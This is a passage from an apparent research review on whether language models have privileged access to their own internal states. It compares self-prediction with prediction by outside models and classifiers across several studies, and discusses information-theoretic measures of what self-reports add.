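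Even then, a model might have access to some features of its activations but not others. Ji-An and colleagues had already proposed that models report directions with a clear meaning more easily than directions without one. If so, a model would succeed on the moral direction and fail on the arbitrary one, as Llama did. A fairer test would use a direction that is easy to learn from activations but hard to predict from the text. The first principal component seemed a good candidate, but the embedding classifier predicted it.

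### Feedback on a fixed sentence

Ji-An and colleagues also tested whether models can control their activations. When they told a model to imitate the sentences with a given label, the activations for the sentence it wrote shifted in the right direction. But a model can cause this shift just by choosing what to write, such as a kind or an unkind sentence. The effect was much smaller when the experimenters chose the sentence.

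*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) redesigned the task so that the text would not reveal the target. The researchers told a model to output the same sentence in every turn and to maximise a score, without saying what the score measured. A probe calculated the score from the model's activations for the sentence, for example by estimating how positive the sentence's sentiment was. The model received a score between 0 and 100 after each of 50 turns. In some sessions the researchers rewarded the opposite sentiment, and in others they gave random scores.

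For neutral sentences from film reviews, the probe's output at the middle layer became more positive over the turns whichever score the model received, even a random one. The four models that Aoki and colleagues tested, from the Llama and Qwen families, showed statistically significant control in some settings, but the effects were small and inconsistent. Aoki and colleagues conclude that the earlier success may have depended on what the text revealed. But their task is also much harder, because a model has to find out by trial and error what raises the score, with only one number per turn as feedback, so it could fail and still be able to report its activations.

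### Predicting the strength of a belief

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, used a more complicated target fact. They studied how models deal with false claims in a prompt. One prompt cites the Encyclopedia Britannica for the claim that Fiat made the Infiniti QX, then asks who made it (the true answer is Nissan). While the model reasons, its activations may reflect both names.

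The researchers used a measure called Belief Dominance to estimate how strongly the activations reflect each name. They copied activations from the reasoning into a separate run of the same model, replacing those at the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and checked whether the name appeared in the model's continuation. The Belief Dominance of "Fiat" is the share of copied activations, over a range of layers and tokens, that led the model to write "Fiat".

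They labeled these scores low, medium or high. In a new prompt, they showed the model 30 questions with their labels, ten for each label, and asked it to predict the label of another question. The model did not answer that question in this run, so it was predicting activations from an earlier one. On factual questions, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B were right 42 to 54% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. On a second task about ambiguous pronouns, Gemma was right 39 to 43% of the time, while Llama's 34 to 35% was not significantly better than guessing.

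Singh and colleagues re-tested the factual task with the original 900 cases. They trained linear classifiers on the layer-0 embeddings of only two names, either the subject of the question and the false answer (Infiniti QX and Fiat) or the true and false answers (Nissan and Fiat). The classifiers' inputs did not include the question, the source of the claim or any sign that the prompt contained a conflict. In the table, "true" and "false" show which answer's Belief Dominance the classifiers were trained to predict.

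| Test cases | Predictor | Llama, true | Llama, false | Gemma, true | Gemma, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original mix | Always the most common label | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Original mix | The model itself | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Original mix | Classifier, subject and false answer | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Original mix | Classifier, true and false answers | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
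| Equal numbers of each label | Guessing | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Equal numbers of each label | The model itself | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Equal numbers of each label | Classifier, subject and false answer | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Equal numbers of each label | Classifier, true and false answers | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

The classifiers did at least as well as the models throughout, though some of the differences are too small to be meaningful. For Llama and the true answer, the gap of two to four points is about the size of the variation between repeated runs. The clearest gap is for Llama and the false answer, where Llama's accuracy falls from 0.54 on the original mix of labels to 0.39 when all labels are equally common, while the classifiers stay above 0.50. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifiers pick up how common the names are in text, since models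 recall facts about common things more reliably and are less easily swayed about them.

This comparison is less even than the one with Ji-An and colleagues' task, where the classifier and the model had the same number of examples. Singh and colleagues trained the classifiers on 450 labelled cases, while the model's prompt contained only 30. The classifiers show that the two names contain usable information about the label, but not that an outsider with only 30 examples could have extracted it, so the models may have needed something more than the names to do as well as they did. However, the models also had the whole prompt and everything they had learned in training about cars and their makers. A classifier trained on the same 30 examples, or another language model given the same prompt, would make a fairer comparison.

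Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had already tested whether their models were only matching patterns in the text. While the model processed the question, they added activations that encoded the false answer. They left the text unchanged, so a predictor that used only the text could not have changed its answers. Gemma then predicted "high" for the false answer in 47% of the factual cases, up from 17%, and "low" in 20%, down from 54%. Llama's predictions moved the same way.

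Singh and colleagues reply that the added activations may act like a change in the prompt's wording. If Llama estimates the label from the names, and the intervention strengthens its internal representation of "Fiat", its estimate will shift even if it has no access to its own beliefs. The intervention does show that the predictions depend on the activations, but everything a model writes depends on its activations. The experiment also measured only which way the predictions moved, not whether they matched the Belief Dominance that the altered activations would have produced.

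### Descriptions of activations in words

Some researchers use a language model to translate activations into words. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) examines two such systems. In both, a target model processes an input, and a second model, the verbalizer, receives the resulting activations and a question about them. Patchscopes, the method behind Belief Dominance, inserts the activations for a single token and usually needs no extra training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts the activations for all tokens and trains the verbalizer to answer questions about them. Like a probe, a verbalizer is limited by the activations it receives, but it also has its own knowledge of the world.

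Earlier work tested these systems on six sets of questions, such as which currency a country uses or which sport an athlete plays. Li and colleagues added an outside baseline in which the same model received the input text and the question but no activations from the target.

| Target and verbalizer | Text only | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.27 |

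On average, the text-only model matched LIT for Llama and beat it for Ministral, but LIT did better on some questions. With Llama, LIT named athletes' sports correctly in 84% of cases, compared with 76% for the text-only model.

The target, the verbalizer and the text-only model all started as copies of the same model. When the text-only model reads the text, it computes much the same activations as the target, and it has the same knowledge of currencies and athletes. The tie therefore shows that these questions cannot reveal whether a verbalizer reads the target's knowledge from the activations or only infers the text and answers from its own knowledge. The activations may still contain information about the target model.

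To test whether the second route was possible, Li and colleagues trained a model on 8.8 million text passages to reconstruct an input from its activations at layer 15. They gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary Llama along with the question. When the reconstruction used all tokens' activations, Llama's average accuracy was 0.64, the same as LIT's. When it used only one token's, the reconstructions were much worse and the average fell to about 0.3, somewhat below Patchscopes. The activations for a whole input therefore preserve the text well enough to explain LIT's average score, though this does not prove that LIT's verbalizer works that way.

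The researchers then separated what the target had learned from what the verbalizer had learned. They invented people, wrote biographies and interviews that gave each a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained the target model on these texts. In one version, the attributes fitted common associations with the names. LIT named the right country in 72% of cases, but a text-only model that had not been trained on these texts did so in 36% from the names alone. When the researchers shuffled the attributes among the people, LIT's accuracy on countries fell to 3%. The verbalizer's answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones that the target had learned. In a third version, with invented names and attributes, both systems scored zero on every question.

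A score of zero could mean that the verbalizer failed to read the facts or that the activations did not contain them. To check, Li and colleagues trained a linear probe on the activations, using a larger set of invented people with at most ten possible answers per attribute. The probe's accuracy averaged 0.25 over the six attributes. Guessing would achieve 0.10 or somewhat more, so the activations probably contained some of the facts, but the evidence is weak.

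Teaching the verbalizer the same facts as the target raised its average accuracy to 0.24 with LIT and 0.35 with Patchscopes. The researchers then replaced the target with an ordinary Llama that had never learned anything about these people. The verbalizer still averaged 0.27 with LIT and 0.37 with Patchscopes, though it should have failed if it had been describing the target's knowledge. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses among the few possibilities, but none can have come from the target's knowledge, because the target's activations could have supplied at most the name of the person in the text.

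## Self-prediction against prediction by a second model

A second language model is a stronger outside predictor than a classifier that uses only word embeddings, because it has much more information about the world. This is especially true if it has been trained on examples of the first model's behaviour. In self-prediction, a model predicts its own behaviour, and in cross-prediction, a second model predicts the first model's behaviour. Binder, Chua and colleagues introduced this design in *Looking Inward* (2025, first posted in 2024). They trained two models on the same record of the first model's behaviour. They reasoned that if the first model then predicted itself better than the second model did, it must have drawn on something besides that record.

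### Hypothetical questions

Binder and colleagues began with ordinary prompts, such as one asking for the next country after Laos, Peru and Fiji. They recorded the model's most probable response, for example "Togo". In a separate conversation, they asked the model what the second character of its response would be if it were given this prompt. The correct prediction was "o".

The model had to predict a property of its response because predicting the response itself would be too easy. It could ignore the hypothetical wording and continue the list. Other properties included whether a number would be even or odd, and whether the model would choose the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning.

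The researchers then fine-tuned each model, training it further on about 30,000 hypothetical questions paired with the correct predictions. The questions came from six datasets, including sentences from Wikipedia, sequences of countries and colours, and business decisions about wealth and power. The researchers kept six other datasets for testing, including sequences of animals and sentences from stories, so that a model could not succeed by remembering answers.

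Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the held-out datasets from 32.6% to 49.4% for GPT-4o, from 26.4% to 48.5% for Llama 70B, and from 16.3% to 37.3% for GPT-3.5. These are averages over properties with different numbers of possible answers, so there is no single chance level. The researchers instead compared the models with a strategy that always guesses the most common answer for a type of question. Before fine-tuning, the models did about as well as this strategy. Afterwards, GPT-4o beat it on some properties but not on others, such as the third word of its output.

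### Training a second model on the same behaviour

Better self-prediction could come entirely from the training examples. To test this, Binder and colleagues trained a second model on the same number and mix of examples. They took these examples from the first model after its fine-tuning, because fine-tuning had slightly changed how it answered ordinary prompts.

| Target model | Self-prediction | Cross-prediction |
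|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (by GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (by Llama 70B) |

Llama predicted itself about 17 points better than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. GPT-4o predicted itself about 13 points better than Llama predicted GPT-4o. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 points.

More training examples did not seem to close the gap. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

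The models had trained only on their single most probable responses, but they also learned to predict how often they would give others. Suppose a model names a cat 60% of the time, a bear 30% and a bat 10%. A perfect prediction of the second character would give "a" a probability of 70%. For animal sequences, self-prediction training reduced the average error in Llama's probabilities from 23.0 points to 8.7, while cross-prediction training reduced it only to 21.3. The training examples contained no information about these probabilities, so this result is harder to explain by memorisation.

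### Changing the behaviour

In another experiment, the researchers changed the behaviour that a model had learned to predict. They trained the fine-tuned GPT-4o further on 1,000 responses by Claude 3.5 Sonnet to ordinary prompts, which also changed how GPT-4o answered other prompts. The new training included no hypothetical questions, so it gave the model no examples of how to revise its predictions.

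On held-out prompts where GPT-4o's behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The gap was widest for questions about whether it would take a particular ethical stance, where 76.0% of predictions matched the new behaviour and 24.0% matched the old. These questions have yes-or-no answers, so every prediction must match one or the other.

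A model that had only memorised facts about its old behaviour would have kept predicting that behaviour. But this experiment compares one predictor's accuracy on two targets, so it doesn't show how well a second model could have predicted the change after seeing the same 1,000 responses.

### Longer responses and other failures

Self-prediction worked only for short responses. *Looking Inward* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, reports that models did no better than guessing the most common answer when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of their response.

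On other tasks the models predicted themselves well, but no better than a second model did. In one, the model had to predict whether it would switch its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama 70B predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%, where guessing would give 50%. The training also did not consistently improve results on broader tests of self-knowledge, or on tasks that required copies of a model to coordinate with one another. The only clear improvement was on a task that closely resembled the training questions.

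### Later comparisons

Researchers have since compared self-prediction and cross-prediction for several other target facts, with mixed results. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested whether a model's statements about language reflect the probabilities it assigns to text. For a grammatical sentence *S*₁ and a nearly identical ungrammatical one *S*₂, they calculated the model's direct preference:

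direct preference = log P(*S*₁) − log P(*S*₂),

where P is the probability the model assigns to the sentence. They also asked the model which sentence was better English, and measured its prompted preference from the probabilities of the replies "1" and "2". If model A has privileged access to its own probabilities, its prompted preferences should match its own direct preferences better than they match model B's, even if A and B are very similar.

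The study covered 21 openly available models with 1.5 to 405 billion weights. Some were copies of one model, OLMo, that differed only in their random starting weights. On 294 sentence pairs that the models did not all judge alike, a model's prompted preferences matched its own direct preferences no better than they matched those of closely related models. The researchers also found no sign of privileged access in a second experiment, in which models chose the better next word for a text. This held even for random sequences of words, which have no correct next word that could lead the models to agree.

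*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Belinda Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reached a different conclusion. The researchers fine-tuned models to predict the results of experiments on a target model. In one task, the target processes "Paris is the capital of" while the experimenters replace some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The predictor must say whether the target's answer will change, and to what. In another, the target answers a multiple-choice question with a hint such as "The answer is B", and the predictor must say how it would answer without the hint. When Qwen3-8B was the target, it did better on both tasks than Llama 3.1 8B, and when Llama was the target, it did better than Qwen.

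In Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the models did not make predictions about themselves. They answered questions about, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, and explained their answers. Other models then used the explanations to predict the answers to similar cases. The researchers measured how much an explanation helped by the normalised simulatability gain (NSG):

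NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

An NSG of 1 means the explanation allows perfect prediction, and 0 means it doesn't help. The researchers replaced each explanation with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations had a higher NSG in all five families tested, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The difference in accuracy is smaller. If predictors were right 70% of the time without an explanation, 4.3 points of NSG would be about 1.3 points of accuracy.

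*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied unexpected behaviour in response to realistic prompts, many of them from real conversations. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only one of 30 when the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". The researchers turned thousands of such experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether a change to the prompt would change the behaviour. They then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer these questions about themselves and each other, using 23,944 examples about each target model. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

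| Study | Models | Target fact | Trained on the target's behaviour? | Self-prediction compared with a second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 21 open models | Which sentence or word the model finds more probable | No | No advantage |
| Belinda Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B | Answer after a change to the activations | Yes | 64.0% against 54.1% for Qwen; 48.6% against 41.7% for Llama |
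| Belinda Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B | Answer without a hint | Yes | 83.4% against 58.1% for Qwen; 63.8% against 56.7% for Llama |
| Mayne and colleagues | 15 models from five families | Answers to similar cases, predicted from explanations | No | Advantage of 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B | Whether a change to the prompt changes a behaviour | Yes | No advantage |

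### What might explain the different results

Song and colleagues suggest that Binder and colleagues found an advantage for self-prediction because they fine-tuned their models to predict themselves. This fits the fact that Binder's models predicted themselves poorly before fine-tuning. But fine-tuning cannot be the whole explanation, because Karvonen and colleagues also fine-tuned their models and found no advantage.

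Another difference is whether a model can work out the target fact before it writes anything. Binder and colleagues speculate that their models do this by self-simulation. Suppose a model is asked what the second character of its response would be if it had to complete "Near the summits of Mount". Its earlier layers might compute the response "Fuji", and its later layers might pick out the "u". A model could do this for a single word or letter, but probably not for a whole film review, which would explain the failures with longer responses.

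Self-simulation would also help with the hint task, because a model can predict its answer without the hint by ignoring the hint and answering the question. The results with Llama as the target fit this idea. When the predictors only had to predict whether the answer would change, Llama scored 74.2 and Qwen 71.3 on a measure that combines precision and recall. The gap grew from about 3 points to 7 when they also had to give the resulting answer correctly.

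In the task with altered activations, the predictor normally received the activations that the experimenters had inserted into the target. When Belinda Li and colleagues trained Qwen to predict itself without this input, its accuracy fell only from 64.0% to 59.9%, still 5.8 points higher than Llama's accuracy with the input. More than half of Qwen's advantage over Llama therefore did not depend on reading the inserted activations. Qwen still had the original sentence and a description of where the experimenters had made the change, so it may have computed its own answer to the sentence and judged whether a change at that place would alter that answer.

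Self-simulation would be much harder in Karvonen and colleagues' task. Many of the behaviours occur somewhere in a long response, and the target fact depends on how often they occur across many responses. The model would have to simulate those responses before answering "yes" or "no".

The researchers also gave the same questions to Claude Opus 4.8, which had no training on the targets and saw only the conversation. The fine-tuned models approached or matched its accuracy but did not clearly exceed it, so there is little evidence that they used anything beyond good judgement about the text.

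Karvonen and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that advantages in self-prediction are fragile, since Binder's team found none for hints and follow-up questions, while Belinda Li's team found a large one for hints. The second is that a broad set of questions requires more training, because both models may have to learn the target's general habits before the target can benefit from information about its internal state. The experiments so far don't distinguish these explanations from self-simulation, and none of them traced a simulated answer through a model's layers.

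### Ties that may hide an advantage

A second model can match the first model's accuracy at predicting itself because the second is better at the task in general. In the "Are you sure?" experiment, Llama may have used some information about itself while GPT-4o compensated with better reasoning. Two predictors with equal accuracy may also be right about different questions.

Testing both directions helps to separate general ability from an advantage in self-prediction. Suppose that accuracy is the sum of three parts: the predictor's ability, how easy the target is to predict, and a bonus for predicting oneself. If acc(A→B) is A's accuracy in predicting B, then

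bonus = ½ × [acc(A→A) + acc(B→B) − acc(A→B) − acc(B→A)].

Each model's ability and ease of prediction appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. For Llama 70B and GPT-4o in Binder and colleagues' experiment, this gives

½ × (48.5 + 49.4 − 31.8 − 36.6) = 14.75 points.

The same calculation for Belinda Li and colleagues' results gives an advantage of 8.4 points for altered activations and 16.2 for hints. Accuracies may not add up this simply, but the calculation makes it unlikely that these advantages come only from one model being better at prediction. It also makes Karvonen and colleagues' result more informative, because a stronger second model could explain a tie in one direction, but neither of their models had an advantage in predicting itself.

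A tie is also likely when the two models are nearly identical. Suppose that A's prompted preferences correlate at *r* with its own direct preferences, and that B's direct preferences correlate at *s* with A's direct preferences. If everything else that affects these preferences is unrelated, A's prompted preferences will correlate at *r* × *s* with B's direct preferences. In Song and colleagues' experiment on grammar, the correlations between prompted and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25. If *r* = 0.25 and *s* = 0.95, the correlations would be 0.25 with A's own direct preferences and 0.24 with B's. With 294 sentence pairs, the experimenters could not reliably detect this difference for a single pair of models.

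Song and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing many pairs of models, some similar and some not. They then tested whether a model matched itself better than its similarity to other models would predict. In the example just given, the model would not pass this test, even though its reports came from its own probabilities. Comparing a model with itself is the case where *s* = 1, so the correlation would be exactly what the formula predicts. Their test could therefore miss a simple form of privileged access.

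Other results in the study support its conclusion better. The average correlation between models from unrelated families was only 0.03 lower than that of a model with itself. If A's prompted preferences came only from its own probabilities, the correlation should fall by half for a second model with *s* = 0.5. The small drop suggests that the prompted preferences mostly reflected what all the models had learned about English, rather than the particular probabilities of the model that gave them.

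The amount of training data also affects the comparison, because with enough examples of the target's behaviour, a second model may learn by observation what the target can work out directly. Belinda Li and colleagues trained models to describe features, which are directions in a model's activations that respond to a certain kind of text, such as city names. With 0.8% of the training data, Llama's descriptions of its own features reached 71% of their final score, while Qwen's descriptions of Llama's features reached only 35% of theirs. A comparison at a single training size can miss an advantage that exists with less data or, if Karvonen and colleagues are right, one that appears with more.

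### Advantages that may come from similarity

A model can predict itself better than another model does without having access to its own internal states. Critics of Binder and colleagues' experiment illustrate this with an analogy. If we split a dataset in half and fit a linear regression and a logistic regression to each half, the two linear models will probably resemble each other more than either resembles a logistic model, because they have the same form. A linear model may therefore predict the other linear model better than a logistic model can, but this wouldn't mean that it has insight into itself. Similarly, Llama may learn to imitate Llama more easily than GPT-4o does because it has the same design as its target and nearly the same weights.

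The paper replies that models do not automatically predict themselves better. Without fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 was worse at predicting itself than Llama 70B was at predicting it. The paper also notes that GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving with more data. These results show that the advantage appears only after training and that the second model could not easily remove it. They don't rule out that similarity made the training more effective for the first model.

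Belinda Li and colleagues' results on features suggest that similarity can matter a great deal. They trained several models to describe the features of Llama 3.1 8B, and another model scored how well the descriptions matched existing ones, from 0 to 100:

| Model that describes the features | Score |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target itself) | 76.2 |
| Llama 3 8B (its predecessor) | 77.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (a version trained to follow instructions) | 77.1 |
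| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after training to translate the target's activations | 74.1 |

The two close relatives did as well as the target itself. For another target, Gemma 2 9B, the version trained to follow instructions scored much higher than the target, 57.1 against 43.5. Models generally described the features better when their own activations were more similar to the target's. For the last row of the table, the researchers first trained a component to translate the target's activations into the form Llama 70B uses. This raised Llama 70B's score by about 10 points, so part of the larger model's disadvantage came from receiving activations in an unfamiliar form.

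Belinda Li and colleagues still describe the result as privileged access, because models explained themselves better than unrelated models explained them. But if privileged access means access that only the target model has, the results for related models count against it. Those results fit better with the view that access is a matter of degree, and that a model can interpret another's activations to the extent that its own are similar.

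Binder and colleagues did not include a close relative of the target in their main comparison. A useful control would be a copy trained the same way from different random weights. The researchers could fine-tune this copy on the target's behaviour and test it on prompts where the two models respond differently. If the copy made its predictions by simulating its own response, it would get these prompts wrong. If it predicted the target's responses to these prompts as well as the target did, the target's advantage over GPT-4o would probably come from how easily similar models learn to imitate each other.

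The advantage that Mayne and colleagues found has a different weakness, because the substitute explanations came from models that were explaining their own answers and had not studied the target. The result shows that explanations contain information specific to the model that wrote them, but an outsider who had studied the target's answers to many cases might have written equally useful ones. Some models had also written out private reasoning before they answered, and could draw on it in their explanations. Gemma 3 models wrote no such reasoning and still had an advantage of 1.7 points, the smallest of the five families.

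### Whether self-simulation counts as access

Critics have also questioned whether a model that simulates its response is introspecting at all. Fine-tuning may have taught it to ignore the words "suppose you were asked". The question about Laos, Peru and Fiji then becomes "What is the second letter of the next country?" A model can answer that with two steps of ordinary reasoning and no knowledge of itself. Models can similarly name the mother of the 42nd US president without first writing "Bill Clinton".

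The authors accept that the hypothetical wording may make little difference. They reply that any capable model could learn who the president's mother was from its training texts, but those texts do not determine which country Llama would name. GPT-4o still could not predict this well after training on thousands of Llama's responses. They add that a model can learn something about itself from some properties. A person can learn about their values by imagining a moral dilemma and noticing what they would do, and a model might similarly learn that it tends to choose the wealth-seeking option.

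Both sides can be right, because they are answering different questions. Self-simulation gives Llama a real advantage over an observer who cannot run Llama, because Llama can produce the response in question. To do this, it need not observe or represent any state it is already in. The behaviour-change experiment doesn't distinguish self-simulation from such self-observation, because further training that changes a model's response also changes its simulated response.

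Self-simulation also helps less in the trivia example. A model can simulate its answer to a question about the holy books of Hinduism without knowing whether that answer is correct. *Looking Inward* makes this distinction because correctness depends on facts about the world, which the model cannot infer from its own response. The simulation might still help if it also showed how strongly the model favoured one answer over others. The paper cites an earlier experiment by Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in which models usually predicted their own knowledge better than a second model did, though the results were mixed.

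In *Introspective Interpretability*, Belinda Li proposes that a model has privileged access only if it explains itself better than a second model with equal resources for training and answering, and with access to the first model's inputs and outputs. This definition excludes self-simulation, because the second model could run the same simulations and make the same observations. In Binder and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o could have queried Llama for the next country, received "Togo" and extracted the "o". GPT-4o would have been right every time, whereas Llama's own predictions were right 48.5% of the time.

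## Why equal accuracy can hide different information

A model's reports about itself and an outside predictor's guesses can be equally accurate but correct on different cases. The reports then contain information that the predictor lacks, but comparing the two accuracy scores doesn't reveal it.

### Two predictors that are each right 800 times

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no cases, such as whether Llama answers a trivia question correctly, and the right answer is "yes" in 500 of them. Llama's report is right in 800 cases, and so is an outside predictor's guess. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the report is no more likely to be wrong where the predictor is wrong. Both are then right in 640 cases (80% of 800) and both are wrong in 40 (20% of 200), so they agree in 680. They disagree in the other 320, and each is right in 160 of those.

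Somebody who has only the outside predictor's guess can be 80% sure of every case. This reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.72, so the guess provides about 0.28 bits per case. The report alone provides the same amount. Somebody who has both can be 94% sure when they agree (640 out of 680), which leaves 0.32 bits of uncertainty, and can only toss a coin when they disagree. The average remaining uncertainty is

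0.68 × 0.32 + 0.32 × 1 = 0.54 bits,

so the two together provide about 0.46 bits. The report adds 0.18 bits to a guess that is exactly as accurate as it is.

Accuracy would not show this gain even if the researchers combined the two predictors. The combination would be right in the 640 cases where both predictors are right and in half of the 320 where they disagree, which makes 800 again. But the researchers would know better which predictions to trust, and the AUC would reflect this by rising from 0.80 to 0.90.

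The gain depends on how far the errors overlap. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, measured this overlap to find out whether people and image-recognition networks go wrong on the same pictures. If two predictors are right with probabilities *p* and *q* and err independently, they agree with probability *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), which is 0.68 in the example. Cohen's kappa compares this figure with the agreement that the researchers observe:

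κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

It is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. The table gives its value for pairs of predictors that are each right 800 times, with errors split evenly between the two kinds of case.

| Cases that both get wrong | Cases on which they agree | Kappa | Bits from both | Bits the report adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.28 | 0 |
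| 120 | 840 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| 40 | 680 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 600 | −0.25 | 0.60 | 0.32 |

Geirhos and colleagues found nearly independent errors between people and networks on line drawings, with a kappa close to zero. But the networks were more consistent with one another than people were, and language models also tend to go wrong together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second, where random choice would give 33% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more. These figures don't measure how often two models fail on the same question, but they make independent errors unlikely for similar models.

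A report can add information to an outside predictor without coming from privileged access. A second outside predictor with independent errors would add the same 0.18 bits. If the baseline already combined two such predictors, the report would add only 0.13 bits.

### Measuring what the report adds

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, defined the quantity that the example calls for. Let *B* be the baseline, here the outside predictor's output, and *R* the report. As before, U*ᵥ* is the average penalty in bits of the best prediction method in a family *V*. The conditional usable information is

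I*ᵥ*(*R* → *Y* | *B*) = U*ᵥ*(*Y* | *B*) − U*ᵥ*(*Y* | *B*, *R*).

It is the reduction in the penalty when a predictor that already has the baseline also receives the report. Researchers can estimate it in four steps:

1. Divide the cases into a training set and a test set.
2. Train one predictor on the baseline and the report together, and another of the same type on the baseline with a constant, such as zero, in place of the report.
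3. Calculate each predictor's average penalty on the test set.
4. Subtract the average penalty with the report from the average penalty without it.

For the 1,000 cases, the penalties add up to 722 bits without the report and 540 bits with it. The difference is 182 bits, or 0.18 bits per case.

The usual practice is to score the report and the baseline separately and subtract, which here gives 0.28 − 0.28 = 0. Hewitt and colleagues describe a more extreme case from grammar. Most words have one usual part of speech, so the word alone predicts it well. Activations that encoded the part of speech only for ambiguous words would score worse than this baseline, even though they would contain exactly the information the baseline lacks.

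Their measurements show a milder form of the problem. In the language model ELMo, the first layer above the word embeddings seemed to provide 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech beyond the embeddings, and the second layer seemed to provide 0.16. When the probes also received the embeddings, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20. Much of the apparent loss between the layers was information that the embeddings already supplied.

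The estimate is sensitive to overconfidence. In the example, the combined predictor should assign a probability of 94% when the report and the guess agree. If it assigned 99%, the measured gain would fall from 0.18 bits to 0.13, because the 40 shared errors would incur much larger penalties. At 99.9%, almost none of the gain would remain, while accuracy would be unchanged. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, observed this in practice. They trained four language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, making ten passes over the same data. The models became less certain of the right answers well before they began to choose wrong ones. By the tenth pass, the estimates of usable information on the test set had fallen to their lowest point, while accuracy was only slightly below its peak.

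The report can also be free text. In *REV*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022) used conditional usable information to score written explanations. Their baseline is an empty explanation that just combines the question with its answer, such as a sentence saying that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. They trained one language model to predict the answer from the baseline alone and another to predict it from the baseline and the explanation. Two older measures based on accuracy gave the empty explanations high scores, while REV, by design, gave them low scores. The same procedure could score what a model writes about itself, but with a different baseline. Chen and colleagues included the answer in theirs because they wanted to know how well an explanation justifies it. In a test of self-reports, the baseline must not contain the target fact.

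### Shared difficulty

Two models that find the same questions hard can predict each other's success without knowing anything about each other. In an earlier study, *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in many subjects. The two models were about equally accurate at predicting a given target's success. Each predictor was trained on about 10,000 questions and tested on about 3,500. One version saw only the question, and the other also saw the target's answer.

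| Predictor and target | Question only: accuracy | Question only: AUC | With the answer: accuracy | With the answer: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama predicts Llama | 77.6% | 0.747 | 80.7% | 0.788 |
| Qwen predicts Llama | 78.2% | 0.753 | 84.4% | 0.875 |
| Qwen predicts Qwen | 83.1% | 0.763 | 84.6% | 0.838 |
| Llama predicts Qwen | 82.8% | 0.732 | 84.4% | 0.784 |

When shown Llama's answers, Qwen judged their correctness more accurately than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since a predictor that knows the right answer can check the given answer against it. When the answers were hidden, the two models were about equally good at predicting whether either model would be correct. The researchers also compared five models as predictors of one another without any training, and again found no consistent advantage for self-prediction. They concluded that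 models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness.

The accuracies in the question-only version are weak evidence for this. Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly and Qwen 83.5%, so a predictor that always said "correct" would have been about as accurate as any of theirs. The AUCs are more informative, because they show that all four predictors had learned something. If we cancel out general ability as in the previous section, the bonus for self-prediction is

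½ × (0.747 + 0.763 − 0.753 − 0.732) = 0.0125,

or about 1 point of AUC. The same calculation gives 0.9 points for the smaller pair of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. With 3,500 test questions, differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

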